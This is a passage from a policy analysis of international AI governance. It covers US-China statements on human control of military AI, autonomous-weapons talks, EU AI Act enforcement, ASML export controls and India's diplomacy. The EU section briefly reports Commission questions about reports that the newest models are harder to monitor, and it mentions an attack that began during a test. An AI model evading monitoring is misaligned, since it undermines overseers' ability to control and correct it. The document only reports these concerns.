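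India wanted more deliberation rather than negotiations and opposed any parallel set of rules outside the CCW. Its delegate said that states face different security conditions and that rules should not stigmatize new technology or impede legitimate research. India has fought wars with two nuclear-armed neighbors, China and Pakistan, so it has reason to avoid limits that either might evade. It could well support a non-binding text in 2028 but is unlikely to support a broad ban.

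### From Lima to Shenzhen

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' written accounts of the meeting include this statement and a promise to develop military AI prudently. The nuclear statement, a single sentence, covers the decision to launch a weapon but not the use of AI in warning systems, which might give a president a false alarm of incoming missiles.

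The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 is broader and much less certain. The American version comes from an interview Bessent gave CNBC the day after the meeting, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, but then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions." The first wording would cover a single drone strike, but the second probably would not.

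According to China's official news agency, Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control." This was Xi's proposal, not an agreement between the two leaders, and the quoted passage does not mention military decisions.

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 (Bessent) | Shenzhen, 2026 (Chinese account) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What humans should control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Any military decision, or only major actions | AI in general |
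| Form | Written accounts from both governments | Television interview | Report of what Xi said |
| Not defined | "Control"; the role of AI in warning systems | "Involved"; "major" | "Control"; whether it covers armed forces |
| Means of checking | None | None | None |

If a commander sent 200 drones to destroy any artillery they found in a valley, and the drones chose the targets, the operation would probably satisfy Bessent's version because a human launched it, even if it counted as major. But each drone would be a lethal autonomous weapon under the December 2025 draft. Washington and Beijing could therefore keep this promise to each other while building the weapons that most other states want to restrict.

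The Americans have already cited the understanding in Geneva. According to Antena 3, they told the review conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but they hesitated to accept a binding treaty.

### Do unverified promises matter?

The case for rules on military AI is strongest with nuclear weapons. Neither president wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so a public promise can reassure both sides even without inspections. Officials in both governments can also cite the promise if a general or a contractor proposes automating a launch, and diplomats can use it as a starting point for more detailed talks.

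The case against a promise to keep humans involved is that a breach would be very hard to detect. Human approval can be a single step in a weapon's software, and an army could remove it with an update that no satellite would see. Human involvement may also mean little, because someone who quickly approves a list produced by AI is still "involved." A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, though each may have had a longer review if several teams worked at once.

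The two powers have also avoided turning the Lima statement into a rule that others could hold them to. A year after Lima, the United States voted against the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command, and China abstained. They may have had other objections to the resolution, which also refers to the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

The Lima statement is probably worth having, because it covers one fairly clear decision that both sides have their own reasons to leave to humans. The Shenzhen understanding is worth much less until the two governments define it, because autonomous weapons can react faster than people, and that advantage in battle gives both sides a reason to use them.

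The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, will be an early test of the Shenzhen promise. Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not released it by late September, IANS reports. If the update weakens the requirement, that would suggest the promise had not changed American policy.

### A treaty without the strongest states

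The majority can act without consensus. Panama suggested in September that the parties look at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority call a conference on a new protocol. States could also write a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, told Reuters in March 2026 that some countries might do this if the review conference failed to agree (Le Poidevin).

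Singapore's delegate argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states best able to build these weapons stayed out. The objection is serious because an army that expects to face autonomous drones will want its own. China's openness to a protocol may not help much. Its 2022 proposal described unacceptable autonomous weapons as systems that nobody can stop once they have started, and few armies would want to buy them.

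Even so, a treaty among most states could do some good by banning sales of autonomous weapons to criminals and other non-state groups and by committing members not to buy the least predictable systems. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said in an NPR report that such groups can easily buy or even build some of these weapons.

A treaty of this kind would work less well for advanced AI, because most of the leading models come from the United States and China. By contrast, dozens of countries can build an autonomous drone, so an agreement among most of them would restrain many producers.

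## Could Europe decide the outcome?

Europe builds few advanced AI models and owns little of the computing power behind them. It could still be a pivotal power if companies apply its rules worldwide, if others depend on something it controls, or if it gathers enough states behind a common plan. The rules are its best chance, because they give the European Commission, the EU's executive, legal power over American developers. Europe's control over chipmaking machines is weaker than it looks because Washington shares it, and its coalitions so far require little of their members.

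### When do companies apply EU rules everywhere?

An EU law required phones sold from the end of 2024 to charge through a USB-C port. Apple had already switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023, because one design is cheaper to make than two. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this kind of influence the Brussels effect in 2012. Companies adopt an EU rule everywhere without any treaty (the de facto effect). Other governments may then copy the rule, sometimes because companies that already comply want their competitors to bear the same cost (the de jure effect).

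Bradford lists five conditions for the de facto effect. The EU's AI Act meets some of them better than others for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

| Condition | Do general-purpose models meet it? |
|---|---|
| The market is too large to abandon | Mostly. The EU's population is large and fairly rich |
| The regulator can enforce its rules | Partly. It has strong legal powers and few staff |
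| The regulator wants strict rules | Yes in 2024, when the EU adopted the Act; less clearly since |
| Companies cannot escape by moving | Yes. The Act covers models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is |
| One version for all markets is cheaper than several | Yes for tests and records, no for features and release dates |

The last condition matters most for advanced AI. A developer trains a model once, so if it has to test the model for hacking skill before selling it in Europe, the result also holds for the same model in Texas. Protection against theft and records of how the developer trained the model are also useful in every market, so these duties should spread beyond Europe fairly easily.

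A rule that stops a release would have much less effect outside Europe. If a model failed a European test, the developer could launch it in the United States immediately and in Europe later or never. Companies already do this. In 2024 Meta chose not to release a model that could handle images in the EU, calling the regulatory environment unpredictable. The EU can therefore probably make developers reveal more about advanced AI everywhere, but it can't stop them from releasing models elsewhere. The Act also requires little of developers for models that they use only inside their American offices, although models can cause harm before release, as in the Hugging Face attack, which began during a test.

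### What can the Commission do to a developer?

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

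The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with $50 billion in revenue would risk a $1.5 billion fine. But the unit that evaluates the models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, which can't fine anyone, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

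Most of the leading American developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, the simplest route to compliance. The code dates from July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first list of signatories, published that August, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

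Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act, though it will be hardest to enforce against Chinese developers that publish their models' weights.

The first serious use of the new powers may follow from this year's accidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor. The newsletter, published by the Future of Life Institute, also summarizes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results.

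As far as is publicly known, the Commission has only asked questions. If those questions led either company to change its safety practices worldwide, that would be the best evidence yet of a Brussels effect on advanced AI.

### Have other countries copied the Act?

A few countries have borrowed from the EU's AI Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses and on models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), too little to deter a large developer. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that sorts AI systems by risk, and Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill in December 2024.

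The EU has influenced the vocabulary of AI laws elsewhere more than the penalties in them. Other governments have taken the opposite approach to the EU. Canada's AI bill died in January 2025, and the law Japan passed that May promotes AI and imposes no fines. Thirty-five countries have also signed a US statement that favors growth over strict regulation.

The EU has also delayed parts of its AI Act. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in products such as toys and medical devices from August 2028 instead of August 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. These are fairly ordinary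 administrative failures, though European companies and the US government had also pressed for lighter rules.

The delay hardly affects the EU's power over advanced AI, because the duties on general-purpose models stayed in place. It does more to weaken the Act as an example for other governments. South Korea began applying its rules for high-impact uses almost two years before the EU will apply its own, so a government deciding whether to copy the EU's rules has no European results to examine.

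The Omnibus also made some rules stricter. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Other countries may well copy the ban, because few governments want to defend such systems, but it does not limit how capable models become.

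### Who controls ASML?

ASML has a monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It buys the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, which makes much of the chokepoint European.

The Netherlands meets Farrell and Newman's conditions for using a chokepoint, since ASML is based there and needs Dutch export licenses. But the United States also has authority over the company. ASML makes part of the EUV light source in San Diego, and American export law can apply to foreign products made with American technology. The EU has common rules for exports with military uses, but national governments issue the licenses, so the EU could not order a cutoff by itself.

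The Dutch restrictions on China have largely followed American requests. They have kept EUV machines from China since 2019, and in 2023 they added the best machines of an older type, deep ultraviolet (DUV). The MATCH Act would cover most of the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Allies would have to adopt the American rules by a deadline or Washington would impose them. The newspaper puts the deadline at eight months, while IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) puts it at 150 days.

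The Dutch government strongly objects to the US bill to curb ASML's sales. On 26 November, Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might become unable to do any business in China, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). He said he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passes, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Reuters.

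The MATCH Act came much closer to passing a week later, on 3 December, when the last congressional leader whose consent it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act may not have to wait for the new majority in January. Lawmakers have softened one part of the act, so that ASML could still maintain restricted machines in China with American permission. An earlier version banned this outright.

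This change protects some of ASML's income but not Dutch control. The right to maintain the machines is also probably Europe's most useful leverage with Beijing. IO+ reports that more than 300 ASML systems operate in China and that, without maintenance, chip plants there would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months. In principle, Europe could offer reliable maintenance in return for Chinese participation in incident reporting or model testing. But under the MATCH Act, it would need an American license to provide that maintenance.

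Europe could try to use ASML against the United States instead, for example by delaying machines for the factories that make Nvidia's chips. The machines already installed would keep working, so the effect would take many months to appear, and Europe would eventually run short of the same chips. Washington could retaliate faster by withholding American parts from ASML.

The chokepoint may also weaken by 2030. Hindustan Times, citing the broker Bernstein, reports that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter this year. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet produced working chips. Still, ASML should keep a large lead for some years because the best machines are so hard to make.

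### How much does Europe depend on America?

The EU produces less than 10% of the world's chips and imports almost all the most advanced ones, including AI chips, from the United States and Asia. The Commission estimates that providers outside the EU supply over 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the EU cloud market, and European providers' share has fallen to 13%, according to a European Parliament study cited in Digital Magazin's *Cloud*.

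Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, warns that "someone else can switch it off" when critical systems run on foreign technology. He co-leads Parliament's work on the Cloud and AI Development Act, a bill the Commission proposed in June 2026 as part of a package on technological sovereignty. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports his remark and the bill's aim to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years.

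Under the bill, governments would sort their cloud services into four levels. Level 1 requires only that data stay in European data centers, and the Commission expects it to cover 70% of government data, Digital Magazin reports. Level 2, expected to cover another 20%, requires that no foreign state be able to shut the service down remotely. Level 3 requires a provider headquartered in the EU and under European control. Only about a tenth of government data would therefore need such a provider, so the plan does more to protect the most sensitive systems than to make governments independent of foreign providers.

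Critics disagree about whether the bill does too little or too much. Irion's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), written with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, argues that it would probably preserve the status quo. A study for CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, puts the cost at €115 billion over ten years, while the Commission's upper estimate is €18 billion (ITPro, *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*). The trade body's members would lose business under the bill. Up to €80 billion of the study's figure comes from effects on private companies, which is partly a guess about how far the Commission would later extend rules that start with public bodies.

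Irion's criticism is more convincing. A government that can move a tenth of its data out of American control is safer in a crisis, but it would still think carefully before a serious confrontation with Washington.

### Can Europe build a coalition?

Europe's most formal coalition on AI is the group of signatories to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. The Council, which is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain, Norway and the United States signed that day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. By September 2025, no signatory had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, to enter into force.

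The convention requires its parties to ensure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, a state can either apply the convention's rules or deal with the risks by other means. The convention excludes national defense, and states may also leave out activities that protect their national security. Most research and development is exempt until a system is in use. These exemptions made the convention easier to sign, but they also exclude most of the dangers that advanced AI creates between states. The convention could help protect people from unfair decisions by an AI system, but it has no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and no inspectors, so a government could not use it to find out whether a foreign model can break into its power grid.

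The EU also formed digital partnerships with Japan and South Korea in 2022 and with Canada in 2023. Ministers use these non-binding partnerships to discuss AI, chips and research. The EU also has a Trade and Technology Council with India, which first met at ministerial level in 2023. These meetings could produce a shared test or a common form for incident reports, but none of the arrangements obliges a partner to side with the EU against the US.

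An ally with as much trade at risk as South Korea may prefer to settle with Washington alone rather than respond jointly with Europe. In late November 2026 the Trump administration was considering a trade investigation into digital rules in South Korea, Australia and the EU, according to SBS News' *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*, which relays Politico. The three would seem to have good reason to respond together, but Seoul had already promised Washington in November 2025 that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies, as part of a deal that also lowered the tariffs it faced.

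Canada is a more promising partner on advanced AI. It signed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September and the Paris text in November. It has also proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter in Uuk's newsletter asks EU leaders to support. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen hopes to work with the new US Congress, though she expects it to take time.

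### American pressure and a divided union

In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest online platforms can treat competitors. Trump responded by announcing an investigation under Section 301 of American trade law, which allows tariffs over unfair practices (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*). He accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

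Four months later, officials were still preparing the investigation. In November they proposed tariffs of 15% to 35% on certain goods from the EU and a dozen other economies. Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries* (2026) explains that these are based on a separate complaint about excess factory capacity. The threat over digital rules is serious, but it had not led to any tariff by then.

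The Commission has continued to enforce its laws. On the first day of the ban on sexual deepfakes, it sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that make such images. It has been more careful with advanced AI and has so far only asked for information. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would be a much better test of whether it will risk American tariffs to enforce the AI Act.

European leaders are also discussing a tax that would fall mainly on large American companies. European Council President António Costa proposed a digital services tax for companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and at least €50 million in Europe. The State Department rejects it, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*. Spain, Denmark, Italy and France support such a tax, Germany is open to it, and Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Malta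 are reluctant. The countries disagree partly because some have more to lose, such as Ireland, which hosts the European headquarters of many of the companies that would pay.

EU governments also disagree about AI itself, and most signed neither the September call nor the Paris text. How much these divisions matter depends on who decides.

| Means of influence | Who decides | Position in early December 2026 |
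|---|---|---|
| AI Act rules for general-purpose models | The Commission | In force; questions sent to two developers |
| ASML's exports | The Dutch government, with the US claiming authority too | MATCH Act on its way into the US defense bill |
| Trade countermeasures under the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument | Member states, by qualified majority (at least 15 of 27, with 65% of the population) | The Dutch are considering countermeasures with the EU |
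| Digital services tax | All 27 member states | Several reluctant |
| EU budget for 2028 to 2034 | All 27 member states, with Parliament's consent | No agreement |

The Commission can enforce the AI Act against developers of advanced models without asking the member states, although in practice it would not ignore the French or German government. By contrast, a single reluctant government can block new money or a new tax. This is another reason market rules are Europe's most usable source of influence.

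### What would Europe have to do by 2030?

To have a decisive influence on how companies test advanced AI, the EU would need enough staff to check developers' claims and the willingness to restrict a model that failed testing. Neither would require a huge budget. Two hundred more evaluators at €200,000 each would cost €40 million a year, excluding computing costs, which is under 0.02% of even the reduced annual EU budget now under discussion. Hiring people who could earn far more at the companies they inspect would probably be harder than finding the money.

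The EU would also have to get other countries to use its test methods. Canada, Japan and South Korea already belong to the network of institutes that compares such methods. If those governments accepted EU test results and the EU accepted theirs, a developer would face one set of tests in several rich markets, and staying out of those markets would become more expensive. This could be done without the US government's consent, but American companies would have to keep giving evaluators access.

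Europe would have to do much more to gain a say over chips. The Netherlands, Germany, France and the European Commission would need to agree on a response to the MATCH Act that was damaging enough for Washington to take seriously. They are working together against the bill but have not said what countermeasures they would take. If they protest but then accept the law, an American official will decide which machines a Dutch company may repair in China.

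On present plans, Europe will not be independent of American technology by 2030. In July the Commission invited bids for AI "gigafactories" (very large data centers), aiming to raise €20 billion in public and private money. That is roughly 3% of what the largest American cloud and internet companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. Tripling Europe's data center capacity in five to seven years would mean growth of 17% to 25% a year, whereas the Institute for Progress expects the computing power available to China to nearly double by the end of 2027. These figures are not directly comparable, because capacity is measured in electricity and newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, but Europe's computing power would probably still grow more slowly than China's.

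The next long-term budget would bring more money only from January 2028, if governments agree on it. EU leaders failed to agree at a special summit in November. Costa had proposed cutting the total from €1.985 trillion to €1.781 trillion. Some governments wanted deeper cuts, while most wanted to protect farm and regional spending. French President Emmanuel Macron called the cuts a strategic mistake that would leave Europe further behind the United States and China, according to Irtafax's *ЄС не погодив семирічний бюджет, Кошта пропонує скоротити видатки на €204 млрд*. Leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December.

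The Commission seems to have accepted that Europe will not lead in building models. According to Digital Magazin, von der Leyen said in September that Europe need not develop the most advanced technology to get the most value from it, and she wants to concentrate on industrial uses. That may be good economic policy, but it also means that Europe's influence over advanced AI in 2030 will depend on access to other people's models. The AI Act gives Europe a legal right to demand that access as long as the developers want to sell in Europe.

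## Could India decide the outcome?

India could help decide which AI institutions developing countries take seriously, but it has almost no say over how companies develop advanced AI. It has more people than any other country and millions of engineers, yet it trains none of the leading models and depends on American companies for its best chips. Its government has joined groups that bring it technology or standing, including some that compete with each other, and has avoided promises that would limit what it can do later.

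### Why India avoids choosing

India stayed out of both blocs in the Cold War. Today it works with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad, a security group. It also belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, with China and Russia. Indian officials call this strategic autonomy. It lets India accept offers from both sides, as long as neither forces it to choose.

India's experience with nuclear rules probably explains some of its caution about AI rules. It refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory because only five states could keep nuclear weapons. India tested a device in 1974, and supplier countries responded by restricting nuclear exports. In 2008, after a deal with Washington, the suppliers made an exception that let India buy civil nuclear technology without signing the treaty. New Delhi could easily conclude that rules written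 early tend to favor the states already ahead, and that a large enough country can wait for better terms.

In AI, India wants affordable access to models and computing, help with development, and a share in writing the rules. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told a BRICS session in 2025 that global governance should both address ethical risks and encourage innovation, according to IBEF, an Indian trade promotion body. In September 2026 he said the Global South must have an equal part in making the rules for future technology, the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports.

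### What the New Delhi summit agreed

In February 2026, India hosted the fourth AI summit, the first in the Global South. Perrigo (2026) writes in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that hundreds of thousands of people came, and the event was partly a trade fair. Fortune (2026) credits it with a $200 billion boost in investment. China was almost absent because the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

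The government delayed publishing the New Delhi Declaration by a day, to 21 February, because it wanted more signatories, Free Malaysia Today (2026) reports. At first, 88 countries and organizations signed. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 90 countries, the EU and IFAD, a UN agency for rural development.

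The United States and China both endorsed India's declaration, as did Russia, Britain, all 27 EU states, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Pakistan, South Africa, Nigeria and Malaysia are not on the list of endorsers. Of the 37 identified signatories of the WAICO treaty, 19 had endorsed the declaration. Evidently, many governments see no conflict between the two.

The declaration covers seven subjects and attaches a voluntary project or document to each.

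| Subject | What the declaration offers |
|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | A charter on spreading basic AI resources more widely |
| Economic growth and social good | A collection of AI uses that other regions can copy |
| Security and trust | A shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network linking research institutions |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
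| Skills | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development |
| Energy and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short declaration. The signatories only "take note" of most of the projects, which is about the weakest wording a diplomatic text can use. The declaration sets no targets and names nobody to run the projects or pay for them. In *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), DFRLab hoped that the UN's Global Dialogue would add the missing accountability, but the Dialogue can't bind anyone either.

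On safety, the signatories recognize the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures," and say that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. They do not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control or the risk thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul. India, China and the United States had all accepted much stronger language at Bletchley. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* notes that the Bletchley declaration acknowledged concerns about loss of control.

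The companies' promises did not address the subject either. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes two voluntary commitments that developers made in New Delhi. The first is to help produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. The second, Perrigo reports, is to make AI work better in under-represented languages. Both would be useful to India, which has 22 officially recognized languages and a large software workforce, but neither would help a government determine whether a new model is dangerous.

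Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the result "another round of generic voluntary promises." She told AFP that American support, after the refusal in Paris a year earlier, showed that the industry approved of the agenda. The timing supports her. On 20 February Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in New Delhi that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI. The declaration the United States endorsed came out the next day, so Washington presumably did not regard it as governance. The declaration also omitted the call for less concentrated markets that signatories had made in Paris.

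The summit got both the United States and China to accept one text, which the Paris summit had failed to do. It also gave developing countries' interests more prominence than earlier summits had. But India won that wide support by asking for very little.

### Pax Silica in February, no WAICO in July

India joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, at the same summit. On 20 February it signed the group's declaration and a separate AI Opportunity Partnership with the United States, according to PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) quotes the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, calling Pax Silica "the coalition that will define the 21st century economic and technological order."

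Trade was part of the reason India joined the US-led Pax Silica coalition. In August 2025 Washington doubled its tariff on many Indian goods to 50%, partly to punish India for buying Russian oil. Early in February 2026 Trump announced a deal to cut the rate to 18%. *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (Roy, 2026) connects the signing to this easing of tensions. *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Coalition To Secure Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Ahmad, 2026) reports that India said it was joining to secure access to key technologies, and that China opposed the move.

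India stayed out of WAICO in July, as Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026) reports. An opinion article, The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), suggests that security concerns and India's other alignments may have been reasons. India may also have been reluctant to join a body co-founded by Pakistan, which fought it in May 2025 with Chinese-made jets, or to help Beijing build an organization on Chinese soil.

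India has lost little so far by staying out. The AI application centers that Xi Jinping promised are also for BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* counts India among the countries that could benefit through them. But The Week warned that India risked isolation, especially since it was about to host a BRICS summit with many WAICO members.

### What BRICS said under India's chairmanship

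That summit took place in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026. Of the ten BRICS members named in *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026), all but India, Egypt and the UAE had signed the WAICO treaty by then. The summit was a good opportunity for the other members to isolate India, but the members adopted the 140-point declaration unanimously.

In the passages on AI, the leaders congratulated India on its February summit and also credited China's Shanghai conference with strengthening cooperation, according to The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026). They called for wider access to AI resources, for reducing potential risks, and for a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem," as quoted in Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026). They also promised to carry out the statement that BRICS (2025) adopted in Brazil,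 which puts the UN at the center of AI governance.

This includes few concrete actions. The leaders discussed a possible fund for startups, but it is still only a concept, according to Abrar (2026), in *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led growth agenda*. BRICS also can't do much about the imbalance in AI capability that bothers its poorer members. Its science academies complained in INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026) that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms," and one of those countries is China, a BRICS member.

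India did get something out of the chairmanship. It kept its place in the main group of emerging powers seven months after joining an American technology group, and the other members didn't penalize it for joining the American one.

### Europe and rules at home

India and the EU have grown closer, mostly through trade. They concluded talks on a free trade agreement in January 2026, after almost two decades of on-and-off negotiation. But India has not copied the EU's AI Act.

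The Indian government published AI governance guidelines in November 2025. They set out seven principles, one of which is to favor innovation over restraint, and conclude that India doesn't need a separate AI law for now. Existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and online content are supposed to cover most harms. The guidelines also propose a national database of AI incidents and give India's AI Safety Institute a role in testing. In February 2026 the government added binding rules requiring online platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video.

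India is willing to regulate AI when the harm is local and visible, but unlike the EU, it does not require developers to assess severe risks from the most powerful models. An Indian database of AI incidents could still be valuable abroad, because accidents in a country with so many users would reveal problems that developers' own tests had missed. The Indian government would have to make companies report incidents and then share the results with other countries.

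### How much leverage does India have?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India. No developer that hopes to serve the whole world can ignore a market of that size. But in late 2025 OpenAI began offering Indian users a free year of a cheaper paid plan, and its competitors made similar offers, so the companies are still spending money to attract Indian users rather than relying on them for revenue.

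India banned TikTok, which had roughly 200 million users there, and dozens of other Chinese apps weeks after a border clash in June 2020 killed 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers. It would find it much harder to shut out American companies. In April 2025, while trying to avoid American tariffs, India scrapped its 6% tax on online advertising. Since it gave up a small tax under that pressure, it is unlikely to ban ChatGPT over a missing safety report.

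Gopal Jain, an Indian investor quoted by Abrar, thinks India's engineers and large domestic market make it a good place to develop AI services for the whole Global South. The engineers are an economic strength, but the Indian government would find it hard to use them in bargaining because it can't easily stop them from working for Google. India also depends on rich countries, the main customers of its software services industry. That industry employs more than five million people, and AI tools may take over part of their work.

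India has only one vote in the UN General Assembly, but it can often persuade other countries to join it, as its declaration's 90 endorsements suggest. Endorsing a voluntary text is easy, however. India didn't sign September's Call for Control of frontier AI, and its support would have helped the appeal's European organizers win over other developing countries.

The government's AI program offers Indian companies and researchers about 38,000 subsidized chips. Even if every chip were as good as an Nvidia H100, they would provide under 1% of the computing power that the Institute for Progress estimates China has available. Private Indian data centers add capacity, but they also run on American chips.

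India also cannot assume it will always have access to American models. Financial Express reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that Anthropic said it had to restrict access for foreigners. This showed customers abroad that the US government can cut off their access to a model even when its developer wants to sell it.

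The November chip rule does not name India among the countries whose buyers need a license. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, attributed this to India's status as a "trusted partner" and said the curbs do not extend to Indian data centers, according to Pravda.Ru's *US Semiconductor Export Controls Unlikely to Disrupt India's AI Infrastructure*. He was only partly right, because the limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies also covers India. The limit should affect India less than Malaysia, because India already keeps many Chinese technology companies out.

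The exemption could also end. The rule allows more countries to be added, and the Commerce Department is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If Chinese customers move from Malaysian data centers to Indian ones, Washington will have a reason to add India.

The dispute with China also limits India's bargaining power with the United States. India and China agreed on border patrols in October 2024 and relations have improved since, but India still can't credibly threaten to switch to Chinese AI for anything sensitive. Washington knows this, so India's threat to look elsewhere is weaker than Brazil's or Indonesia's. India's best alternative is to run downloaded Chinese open models on its own machines.

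### Four other states courted by both sides

The UAE, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil have all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and each has something that the leading powers want.

| State | Groups it has joined | Signed the Call for Control | November chip rule | Main strength in bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Pax Silica, BRICS | No | Not named | Users and engineers |
| UAE | Pax Silica, BRICS | Yes | License needed, except in deals among preapproved entities | Money and energy for data centers |
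| Singapore | Pax Silica | Yes | License needed, except for certain US-linked companies | A business hub close to many markets |
| Indonesia | WAICO, BRICS | No | Same as Singapore | About 280 million people |
| Brazil | WAICO, BRICS | No | Same as Singapore | More than 200 million people, clean electricity and rare earths |

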